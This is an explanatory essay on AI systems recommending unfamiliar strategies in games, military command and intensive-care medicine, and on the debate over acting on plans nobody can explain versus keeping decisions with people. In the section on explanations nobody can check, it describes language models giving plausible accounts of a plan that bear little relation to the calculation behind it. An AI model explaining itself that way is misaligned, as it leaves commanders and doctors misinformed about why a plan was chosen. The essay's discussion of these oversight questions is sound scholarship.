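# Unfamiliar AI strategies in military command and medicine

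## How machines arrive at strategies people would not choose

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn by maximising a score sometimes recommend unfamiliar strategies, which are plans or treatments that competent practitioners would rarely or never choose. These strategies may be better or worse than the practitioners' own choices, and the people who receive them often cannot tell which. The problem first became famous in board games, poker and simulated air combat. It now concerns military command and medicine, where a wrong choice can kill people.

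In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march his army deep into enemy territory, leave his supply lines behind and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster because the plan broke the accepted rules about secure supply and concentration of force, but he carried out his part because he knew and trusted Grant, and Vicksburg fell. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask what a commander should do when software proposes such a plan. The commander doesn't know the software as Sherman knew Grant, and if it cannot explain its reasons, he or she may be unable to tell a brilliant plan from a broken one.

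The doctor's case is smaller and more frequent. A patient in intensive care has dangerously low blood pressure from an infection. Most doctors would give fluid through a vein and then add a drug that tightens the blood vessels. The doctor has to write a prescription within minutes, and a program on the ward recommends much less fluid and much more of the drug than any colleague would give, with no explanation beyond an estimated chance of survival.

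### Reinforcement learning

Much of this strange advice comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system learns by trial, or from records, which actions earn the most reward over time. A small example shows the parts. Suppose a program must bring a supply convoy to a town. The state is the present situation, such as where the convoy stands. An action is a choice open in that state, here a short road or a long one. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what follows: −1 for each day of travel, +10 for arrival and −20 if an ambush destroys the convoy. The short road takes one day and carries a one-in-four risk of ambush at its end. The long road takes four days and is safe. The value of each choice is the total reward it brings on average:

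Short road: −1 + (0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × −20) = 1.5

Long road: −4 + 10 = 6

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy here sends the convoy by the long road. After three days the convoy has a score of −3 and has not arrived, so anyone who judged the plan by its running total would call it a failure. A chess player who gives up a piece for an attack twenty moves later also looks worse off at first. The best policy also depends on how the designers set the scores. If they set no penalty for a lost convoy, the short road scores higher, at 6.5.

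For longer problems, researchers define the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, R is the immediate reward and P is the probability of reaching the next state s′. The sum runs over all next states, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less when it is below 1 (in the convoy example it is 1). The equation has no term for what people usually do.

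A program seldom starts out knowing the probabilities of different outcomes, so it has to learn by acting. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in simulated air combat. The agent acts, the simulator returns a new state and a reward, and over many repetitions the agent learns a policy that earns a high total reward. This takes less time when the simulator runs faster than real time. Designers can speed up learning further by adding small intermediate rewards for moves that experts consider good, but DeMay and colleagues warn that these rewards often encourage behaviour that nobody intended. They also keep the agent from finding some of the best policies, because the developer has fixed part of the solution in advance. An agent rewarded only for winning is not tied to expert opinion in this way.

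### Search and self-play

In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues' laboratory at Johns Hopkins kept a pool of earlier versions of its air-combat agent. The newest version fought opponents from this pool, facing skilled ones more often than weak ones. Once it won a large enough share of its fights, the program added a copy of it to the pool and continued training. The opponents therefore improved along with the agent, and no human pilot had to supply examples.

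AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started closer to human practice. Google DeepMind describes two neural networks, one that selects the next move and one that predicts the winner from a given position. Training began with thousands of expert games and continued with self-play. During a match, the program also searched ahead, following only the most promising continuations and choosing the move that led most often to a win. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) explain in *AlphaZero* that it began with random moves and the rules of the game, and became more likely to choose moves that led to wins. Nine hours of training were enough for chess. In play, it examined about 60,000 positions per second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. Its strength therefore came more from learned judgement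 about which lines to examine than from the amount of calculation.

In games with hidden information, players need to vary their actions, because a player who always bets high on good cards reveals them. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, learned how often to take each action. Brown and Sandholm (2017) had it play simulated hands against itself and keep a tally, called regret, of how much more each action would have earned than its average choice. For example, if folding returns 0 chips, calling loses 2 and raising wins 4, and the program has been choosing evenly among them, its average is about 0.67. The tally for raising then goes up by 3.33 and the tally for calling falls by 2.67. The program raises more often in later hands, until the copy playing the opponent adjusts and the advantage shrinks. After enough hands, the mix of actions approaches one that no opponent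 can beat on average.

### Records of past decisions

A hospital cannot let a program learn by trying random doses on patients, and no simulator reproduces the human body as exactly as a program reproduces the rules of chess, so medical programs usually learn from patient records instead. Intensive care records show each patient's measurements (the state) and the fluids and drugs that staff gave (the action) hour by hour, and whether the patient survived (the reward). From thousands of these records, a program can estimate how patients in a given state fared after each dose, and recommend the dose with the highest estimated value. The best-known medical examples are systems for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

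A program that learns from human decisions can still give unfamiliar advice if it is designed to maximise survival rather than copy the most common dose. If 95 of 100 past patients in the same state received a low dose and 66 of them lived, while the other five received a high dose and four lived, the survival rates are 69 and 80 per cent. The program therefore favours the high dose, which doctors rarely gave, based on only five patients. It can also combine one doctor's morning choices with another's afternoon choices into a course of treatment that no patient in the records received from start to finish. Its developers must then use old records to estimate how well a policy that nobody followed would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation.

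Armies have fewer records of this kind. A campaign happens once, against an enemy who may never fight the same way again, so military developers rely more on simulators and war games.

### Language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next fragment of text in a very large amount of human writing. At that stage they tend to follow what people have already written, which means doctrine for a military plan, and textbooks and guidelines for a treatment. Developers then train them with rewards, through reinforcement learning. Here the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment and the policy is the model. If the reward depends on whether the finished answer is correct, training can strengthen lines of reasoning that were rare in the human text.

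In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) traces this development from AlphaGo, which his company built. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove mathematical statements, and Google's latest Gemini models use some of the same techniques. Another descendant, the coding agent AlphaEvolve, found a new way to multiply matrices. Mathematics and programming suit this training because a computer can check a proof or run the code. No comparable check exists for a battle plan, and a treatment may take weeks to show its result, so developers in those fields have to reward something else, such as success in a simulation or the approval of expert raters. Rewarding approval pushes the model back towards familiar answers, while rewarding success in a simulation pushes it towards whatever wins there.

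### What happened in the games

The matches that made unfamiliar strategies famous took place between 2016 and 2020. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the previous decade, by four games to one. Professional commentators at first took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, Hassabis recalls, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google reported soon after the match that the system had put the odds of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure measures only how far the move was from ordinary play, though people repeat it as a measure of genius. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same odds, and it won him the game.

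AlphaZero had an unfamiliar habit of giving up pieces early for advantages that appeared much later. Silver and colleagues report that in 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of its calculations, describes a case in which AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes the opponent into pushing a pawn one square, and retreats. In one continuation AlphaZero examined, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a poor trade by the usual count, and then goes on developing its pieces. The trade works because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king, and White loses if the pawn is still on its original square. AlphaZero also rediscovered much that people already knew, including common openings and the importance of king safety, so it departed from human play only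 in some respects.

Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals in January 2017 and beat each of them. According to Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot. Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, and it could balance about ten bet sizes, while people manage one or two. Most of its bet sizes came from earlier poker programs, but it learned for itself when to use them and how often. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* adds that professionals later tried to copy its methods and often could not execute them. That difficulty matters outside poker because soldiers and nurses have to carry out whatever plan a machine proposes.

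In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set an AI agent from the small company Heron Systems against an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated close combat with guns. The agent won largely by firing head-on as the two aircraft flew towards each other. *AI’s Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) gives the score as 15–0, but DARPA's official account, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), gives 5–0, as do DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory hosted the contest. The larger number probably counts shots, since a Navy squadron commander who reviewed the five fights in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* found 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the pilot.

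The same commander says the tactic was unfamiliar because training rules forbid head-on gunshots, which risk a collision, so pilots never form the habit, and because the chance to fire lasts only about three seconds. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the agent came within 100 feet of a collision, whereas pilots in training normally keep 500 feet apart. The agent also had perfect information about the other aircraft at every moment, which no real sensor provides. DARPA's programme manager spoke of a "limited environment". The follow-on programme has since flown such agents on a test aircraft, the X-62A, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

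Game-playing agents that once took a large laboratory to develop can now be trained cheaply. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces. Ataraxos combines self-play with a network that estimates what the opponent is hiding, and its training cost a few thousand dollars. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a computer game of territory and armies in which players cannot see the whole map, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Hidden enemies and long plans therefore do not by themselves prevent machines from learning to play well. However, all these games have fixed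 rules and an undisputed winner, and Scharre notes that game-playing agents can struggle after even small rule changes.

### Four properties that come apart

A commander or doctor needs to know which of these qualities an AI strategy has, because "alien", "superhuman", "inexplicable" and "lightning-fast" mean different things. Discussions of these cases tend to treat them as one quality.

A strategy can be unfamiliar without being good. AlphaZero began training by playing random moves, which no competent player would have chosen and which lost to any sensible play. An ordinary strategy can also be better than human play. Scharre observes that AI agents gain much of their advantage by avoiding careless blunders. After losing to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz realised how much his own play depended on forcing opponents into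 mistakes.

A strategy's unfamiliarity is also separate from whether it can be explained. A neural network is equally opaque whether it recommends the usual dose or a bizarre one, but a doctor who already agrees has no reason to ask for an explanation. The head-on gunshot was unfamiliar and effective, yet a pilot could explain it in a paragraph. A system can also act fast without inventing strategies. Aegis, the air and missile defence system on US Navy warships, can react when its operators are overwhelmed, but Breaking Defense describes it as rigid software that executes rules its programmers wrote in advance.

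Researchers disagree about whether unfamiliar strategies must also be hard to explain. Hill and Blair hold that the more creative a machine's judgement is, the harder a commander will find it to understand at first sight. Schut and colleagues tested how much study can help people understand such strategies. They extracted patterns from AlphaZero's network that did not appear in human games, and gave four grandmasters puzzles built on them. The players then studied AlphaZero's own lines and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Their scores rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points, with one player going from 0 to 42 per cent. The sample is tiny, answers counted as right only if they matched AlphaZero's, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. One grandmaster solved a puzzle involving space and sacrificed material before the lesson but missed a related one afterwards. Still, a few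 dozen examples were enough to teach some of the world's best players ideas that had looked unnatural to them. This is compatible with Hill and Blair's claim about first sight, because the grandmasters had time to study, which a commander under attack does not.

Trusting an AI agent's speed also takes a different kind of trust from relying on its unfamiliar strategies. Scharre expects armed forces to accept an agent with quicker reflexes more readily than one whose long-term plan they cannot follow, because the purpose of quick reflexes is obvious.

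### Advice and autonomous action

The professions that receive unfamiliar advice already have methods for choosing what to do. A military staff drafts several courses of action, which are worked-out plans for achieving the commander's aim. Officers discard those that the available forces cannot carry out, then play out the rest move by move against an imagined enemy. They compare the results on criteria such as expected losses, speed and security of supply, and the commander decides. A plan like Grant's would score badly because the criteria include the rules it breaks.

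A doctor in intensive care works in shorter cycles, setting a target such as a minimum blood pressure, giving some fluid or starting a drug at a low rate, then measuring again and adjusting. The doctor can therefore try part of a strange recommendation by raising the dose a little, watching the patient for half an hour, and lowering it again if the patient gets worse, whereas an army that has abandoned its supply line cannot easily reverse the decision. But the quick measurement can also mislead the doctor, because a better blood pressure this afternoon does not guarantee that the patient will be alive next month.

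A decision-support system is software that makes recommendations while a person formally decides. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways include systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or present a commander with ranked courses of action. An autonomous system carries out its own choices. Aegis can do both. It recommends which targets to shoot down and with which weapons, but its operators can also switch it to automatic and let it fire on its own. The time available often determines which arrangement is practical. Nobody can consult an adviser during a three-second head-on pass, whereas a staff may have days to examine a campaign plan.

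The systems in the famous games all acted autonomously. No pilot could reject the head-on shot, and the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board had no say in where they went. Hill and Blair worry that commanders could end up in that programmer's role, formally in charge but in practice carrying out a strategy they do not understand. A person using a decision-support system can still refuse its recommendations, and the quality of the outcome depends on how well that person judges when to do so.

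## The case for acting on plans no one can explain

Refusing a machine's strange advice does harm when the advice is good. Some military writers and philosophers of medicine therefore hold that a commander or doctor should sometimes act on a recommendation nobody can explain, if there are other grounds for trusting it. Hill and Blair give the fullest military version of this argument. They argue that advanced AI will out-think commanders in some domains, and that its most original plans will be the hardest to grasp. They also argue that nobody will be able to verify its explanations in time, and that an army that rejects such plans may lose to one that accepts them. They conclude that armed forces need a way to trust a plan without understanding it.

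### The War College debate

The argument goes back to a two-day conference at the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, which Hill helped to organise. Breaking Defense reported on it in April 2019. The reporter was probably Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. Liptak, in *The [AI]nformation battlespace*, who also took part, lists him among those present.

Working groups asked how AI would change the traditional principles of war, such as keeping plans simple and having a single commander. Simplicity seemed to matter less, because robots can carry out complicated orders and human soldiers need to understand only their own part. The groups had more difficulty with the principle of a single commander. According to Breaking Defense, participants could not settle whether an officer who approves a plan he cannot understand is really in command. One expert pointed out that software can prove its plan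 is the best available given the information it has, but the proof would be far too long for anyone to check. Another participant asked when a commander should stop trying to understand and "hit the I-believe button". The report warned that an officer who never does so will pass up plans that would have worked, and may be outmanoeuvred by an opponent who trusts his machine.

The conference's everyday example was Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each delivery to whatever shelf is free. Ketchup ends up beside laptops and only the computer has a record of where everything is, but the company saves time and money. The example makes the case for unexplained plans look stronger than it is, because Amazon can measure every day whether orders leave faster, and anyone can explain random storage in two sentences.

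Hill wanted to follow the conference with war games, like those the US Navy used between the two world wars to prepare for war in the Pacific. Liptak reports that he left for the private sector before that happened. By 2025 he was back at the college, and he wrote "Alien Oracles" with Dustin Blair, an officer at Army Cyber Command.

### Whether machines will out-plan commanders

Hill and Blair are confident in machine strategy because a neural network can find patterns in more war games and sensor readings than any staff could study, and because self-play lets it explore options that people have never tried. They limit the claim to "certain complex domains", and their examples of superior strategy come from games.

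War, however, has no fixed rules. Scharre expects unfamiliar machine tactics to be a real military advantage, but gives examples of how badly game-playing agents can cope with change. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the computer game Dota 2, won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games. But when OpenAI let an audience choose a poor line-up of characters for it, the agents kept to their usual tactics and played badly. Each time the game's developer released an update, OpenAI's researchers had to adapt the model by hand. Agents in such games also relied heavily on their skill in small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning, which a campaign needs most. Scharre recommends that armed forces run more experiments and war games to learn where the machines fail. This argument supports developing the machines, but it gives a commander little reason to accept a particular plan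 today.

### What Vicksburg proves

According to Hill and Blair, original plans are hard to grasp because officers understand plans through familiar rules, historical parallels and clear chains of cause and effect. Training a system only to win does nothing to keep its plans understandable in those terms. With time to study these plans, officers can come to understand them better, as the chess grandmasters did.

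Advocates of acting on unexplained plans cite the Vicksburg campaign, in which Sherman carried out a plan he thought was wrong. In *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*, Grant confirms that soldiers had regarded it as "an axiom in war" that a large army must operate from a supply base and guard it. He also recalls that on 18 May 1863, as he and Sherman looked down on the ground near the city where Sherman's attack had failed the previous December, Sherman told him that he had felt no positive assurance of success until that minute.

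But Grant could explain his unorthodox plan in ordinary language. He writes that the elections of 1862 had gone against the war, voluntary enlistment had nearly stopped, and a retreat would have made conscription impossible to enforce, so the army had to go forward to a decisive victory. He also had some evidence that it could survive without its supply line. In December 1862 Confederate cavalry had cut the railway behind him, and Grant writes that his troops found abundant supplies as they withdrew. Sherman could hear these reasons and still disagree, which put him in a better position than a commander who cannot find out why a machine recommended a plan.

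Sherman was also under orders, whereas a commander does not take orders from software and has to answer for the decision. And people remember Vicksburg because it worked. A fair test would also count the bold plans that broke the same rules and ruined the armies that tried them. The most important difference is still that Sherman trusted Grant, and Hill and Blair conclude that trust in a machine must likewise come from results. The example therefore supports following an adviser despite doubts about one plan only when the adviser has a good record.

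### Explanations that nobody can check

When an officer asks a model to explain its plan, the model can produce a plausible account that bears little relation to the calculation behind it, and the officer may become more confident without knowing any more. Hill and Blair compare the likely answer to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which accounts for the presents and satisfies the child but has nothing to do with how the presents arrived. They do not think training officers to be sceptical solves the problem, because scepticism takes time. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders questioned the system's logic and decided more slowly.

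Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, find a similar difficulty in medicine. A black box is a system whose workings people cannot follow. Suppose a black box diagnoses skin cancer from a photograph of a mole, and a second program produces a heat map of the features that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The doctor must trust the second program to describe the first correctly, although the second may be just as obscure. Adding a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

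A staff can check a good deal of a plan without knowing how the machine arrived at it. Officers can work out whether the trucks can carry enough fuel, whether a bridge will bear the tanks, and what happens if the enemy moves first. These checks work even if the machine's explanation is false. Hill and Blair reply that wartime pressure makes exhaustive analysis unrealistic, which is convincing for missile defence but much less so for a campaign that takes weeks to prepare. The harder problem is that a novel plan often depends on a prediction about how the enemy will react, which no calculation of fuel or bridge loads can confirm.

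### The comparison with drugs

Doctors already use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that programs should be judged by the same standard. If careful tests show that a program does its job better than the alternatives, they say, a hospital that insists on a less accurate one because it is easier to understand will harm patients.

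Proponents also argue that a convincing explanation is often a poor guide. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also tested whether beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, taken together, could protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early, after those taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

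The same defenders caution that accuracy at predicting what happens under ordinary care does not show what will happen if the doctor does something else. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care could have killed them. A program that recommends an unusual dose is predicting what will happen under different care, so it needs evidence from patients who received such doses.

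Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor may believe a program's result if the program produces trustworthy results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. To assess its reliability, its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether the answers depend on some quirk of the model. The program's record of success and failure in use also counts as evidence, as does the judgement of experts.

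Doctors can believe a program's result and still disagree about whether to act on it. A program may reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both can say they are putting safety first.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many programs change as they receive new data. They add that circumstances change too, and imagine a program that correctly learns to suspect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may go on exaggerating the danger, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Such overtreatment is hard to see in individual patients, and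 they argue that only randomised trials can expose it. They also warn that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain a hidden judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, reply that their list of evidence is open to additions, and that doctors must be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the data behind it are good. They do not deal directly with the point about trials. Requiring doctors to judge whether an output is reasonable also brings back the original difficulty, because good but unfamiliar advice is the kind that looks unreasonable to a competent doctor. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the wider dispute, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that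 lacks an explanation.

The comparison with drugs is strongest when a program has been tested like an approved drug, including in a trial that compares patients treated with and without it. No similar test is possible in war. A system that gives disastrous advice in one case out of 100 would get through 300 independent cases without a disaster only about 5 per cent of the time, so 300 clean cases are fair evidence that a system's true rate is below one in 100. A large group of hospitals can collect that many sepsis patients, but no army fights 300 comparable campaigns.

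Even the campaigns that take place are hard to learn from. Pfaff (2026) notes in *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, that a failed plan may have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. Ordinary measures of reliability work for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can check its answers and retrain it. These measures are least useful for plans and for predictions of what an enemy intends. Hill and Blair's substitute for trials is to compare the outputs of several independently built systems.

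### The enemy who trusts his machine

Commanders cannot wait for perfect evidence if their opponents are already using such systems, and this is why competition carries so much of Hill and Blair's argument. A simple calculation shows what it adds. Suppose an ordinary plan has a 50 per cent chance of success. A strange plan has an 80 per cent chance if it is sound and a 10 per cent chance if it is flawed, and p is the probability that it is sound. The strange plan is the better choice if:

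0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.5

This holds when p, the probability that the plan is sound, is above about 0.57. If the enemy has a good machine and the ordinary plan's chance of success drops to 30 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.29, so a commander could rationally choose a plan that is probably flawed. But the enemy's machine may also be good at countering strange plans. If it cuts a sound plan's chance of success from 80 to 50 per cent, the threshold rises back to 0.5. This calculation also treats all failures as equally bad, although an army that has abandoned its supply line may lose far more than one that fails with an ordinary attack. Competition can lower the confidence a commander needs, but it doesn't help the commander estimate p, and an enemy gains nothing by trusting a bad machine.

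The US government now applies the argument from competition to military AI in general. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla, *From development to doctrine*). Alignment here means the match between what a system does and what people want from it. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks.

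Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success by how fast the forces adopt new technology, not by how reliable it is. This objection is serious on Hill and Blair's own terms, because they want results to justify trust, and an army that cuts back testing to move faster will know less about whether its machine's plans are sound.

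### Lacey's stronger claim

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He argues that any force that keeps people "in the loop" (approving actions) or "on the loop" (supervising with the power to intervene) will lose once AI reaches artificial general intelligence, the ability to do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He imagines thousands of drone swarms fighting at once. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 on its first target, software immediately reassigns the rest, and a side that pauses for human approval loses its forces while it waits.

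Lacey later relaxes the condition, writing that it would make little difference if general intelligence never arrived, because war is a matter of attrition and the American forces have enough recorded exercises, tests and simulations to train a system specifically for fighting. He also points to the speed of AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign. But a system that is excellent at assigning drones to targets may still be poor at judging what an enemy government will do next. Lacey admits that the systems may prove brittle and collapse when they encounter something outside their training data. He would keep well-trained human forces ready for the fighting that follows, but they would enter the war only after the machines had failed.

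Lacey leaves two important decisions to people. They must decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have already brought the world close to nuclear war, though defences must be able to respond to an attack without waiting for permission. People also write the commander's intent, which states what the force is to achieve and within what limits. He expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages and to be the last order the commander gives the system.

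Teams of officers and AI would prepare this document in peacetime, running thousands of simulations and offering the most promising options to the staff. The officers would have time to study a strange plan before adopting it, and Lacey wants them to understand war in more depth than any earlier staff. If people are removed from a battle that lasts seconds, as he argues they should be, understanding the plan beforehand becomes more valuable, because nobody will be able to correct a mistake in time once the fighting starts. His argument therefore doesn't support approving a war plan that nobody understands.

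## The case for keeping the decision with human judgement

Many writers on war and medicine want a person to make the final choice even when the machine has a good record. They give four reasons: somebody has to answer for a death, the aims of a war change during the fighting, human judgement declines without practice, and doctors owe patients an explanation of their treatment. These reasons support different amounts of human involvement, and some would allow a person to act on a plan that nobody can explain.

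### Answering for a death

When soldiers die carrying out a plan, their families and the commander's superiors can ask why the commander chose it. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) lists what a person needs to be morally responsible for a decision: freedom, knowledge, the capability to decide, and a reasonable chance of foreseeing the consequences. A commander who approves an unexplained plan is free to refuse it, but can foresee its consequences only by relying on the fact that the system's advice has usually worked before. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) warns of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm.

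Requiring a human to sign off on an AI's decision does not ensure that the human can judge it. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to permit the firing. The operator formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them, and Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for the mistakes. A commander who receives a surprising plan from an AI has more time, but the plan breaks the principles she would normally use to assess it. She can rely only on the system's general record, which other people were responsible for establishing.

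Simpson concludes that responsibility moves to the institutions that test, authorise and regulate the system. A commander who uses it as directed gets neither the blame if the plan fails nor the credit if it succeeds. On this view, somebody is always responsible, but there may be nobody to blame, for instance when a system mistakenly kills a civilian but its use was proportionate to the expected good. Simpson holds that commanders have a duty to follow a system's plans if the military knows that they achieve its objectives better and at less risk.

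This is a good answer to the fear that nobody would be responsible, but it assumes that the authorising body has the evidence. Simpson points out that nobody can know in advance whether a surprising plan is riskier than an ordinary one. Nobody can know afterwards either, because the other plan was never tried. No army can test campaign plans on hundreds of similar cases, so the authorising body may know little more about a plan than the commander does.

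Unfamiliar plans also move risk from some soldiers to others. Simpson's example is a system that sends a tank into a town where infantry would normally go, perhaps because it has calculated that few enemy soldiers are in the streets. The tank's crew face a danger that standard tactics would have spared them. They can reasonably ask their commander for a reason, and the procurement office's approval of the software is a poor one.

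### Control, deliberation and command

People who want to keep the decision with human judgement usually call for meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power to be responsible for what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take four common elements from earlier reviews. Operators need training and clear information about the system. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Developers must test the system until it behaves predictably and reliably. Rules on accountability must cover the system from design to retirement.

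Drinkall thinks some of these conditions suit weapons better than advice. A button that aborts an attack does not help an officer choose between three campaign plans. Drinkall therefore proposes meaningful human deliberation as a precondition for control. This is the capacity to assess and compare machine-made courses of action critically, with enough time and enough knowledge of the system's limits to do so. Drinkall expects language models to weaken this capacity, because they write fluent justifications for whatever they recommend and because armies use them to speed up decisions.

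Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with meaningful human command. They borrow the idea from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. In their fictional example, a commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, tells it to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for permission but has lost its radio link, so it takes the detour anyway because the purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour when the message gets through.

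Devitt, who introduced the phrase, used it in a stricter sense. Devitt modelled the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what doctors may do to them once they can no longer decide. Commanders would study a system's behaviour in simulation, slowed down if the system normally acts too fast to follow, and then sign an "advance control directive" that authorises particular actions.

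If a machine proposes a march like Grant's, meaningful human control requires that the commander can stop or change it once it has begun. Meaningful human deliberation requires that the commander has the time and knowledge to compare the plan critically with others before approving it. Under meaningful human command as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, the commander sets the aim of taking the city and the losses he or she will accept, and the machine may abandon the supply line if it stays within those limits. Under Devitt's version, the machine may do this only if somebody has authorised that kind of move beforehand. Of these, only deliberation requires a person to judge the strange plan itself.

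Command also assumes that the machine is the subordinate, but the relationship is closer to the reverse when software drafts the plan and soldiers carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams directed by a machine.

### Aims that change during a war

The argument from purpose goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who described war as an act of policy. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) lists questions he thinks no machine can settle, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. The answers change during the fighting because events on the battlefield alter what governments want and can sustain. Grant pressed on towards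 Vicksburg partly for political reasons, and a system scored only on casualties and ground held might have recommended the retreat he ruled out.

Simpson notes that AlphaGo, which was built only to maximise its probability of winning, would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. The margin hardly matters in Go, but in war a narrow victory may leave the enemy able to attack again in a few years. Whoever decides what a military system should maximise is therefore making a political decision. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political choices that are built into software, where commanders cannot see them and nobody is accountable for them.

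Part of Johnson's argument is out of date. He describes AI as statistical pattern-finding that works in stable settings and fails in new ones, but current language models can discuss political aims and revise a plan when someone changes those aims. Still, being able to reason about a country's aims does not give a machine the authority to choose them, even if it plans perfectly.

The argument does not show that people must also choose the plan. Even Lacey, who would remove people from the fighting, leaves the aims to them. But people often discover what they want only when they see the options. In the story of the wounded soldier, the commander looks at three routes before deciding how much delay to accept for better concealment. A government that never examined its machine's plans would miss many of the choices it was supposed to make. A government also needs the power to halt a plan when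 its aims change, which is a reason to be wary of any unfamiliar plan that cannot be reversed.

### Judgement that needs practice

Clausewitz used the French term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat stress that this ability is only partly inborn and that officers develop it by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty. They fear that AI will take away this practice. An officer who accepts the recommended plan in every exercise never has to make one, and after ten years may be unable to recognise a bad recommendation, in which case requiring human approval would no longer protect against bad plans.

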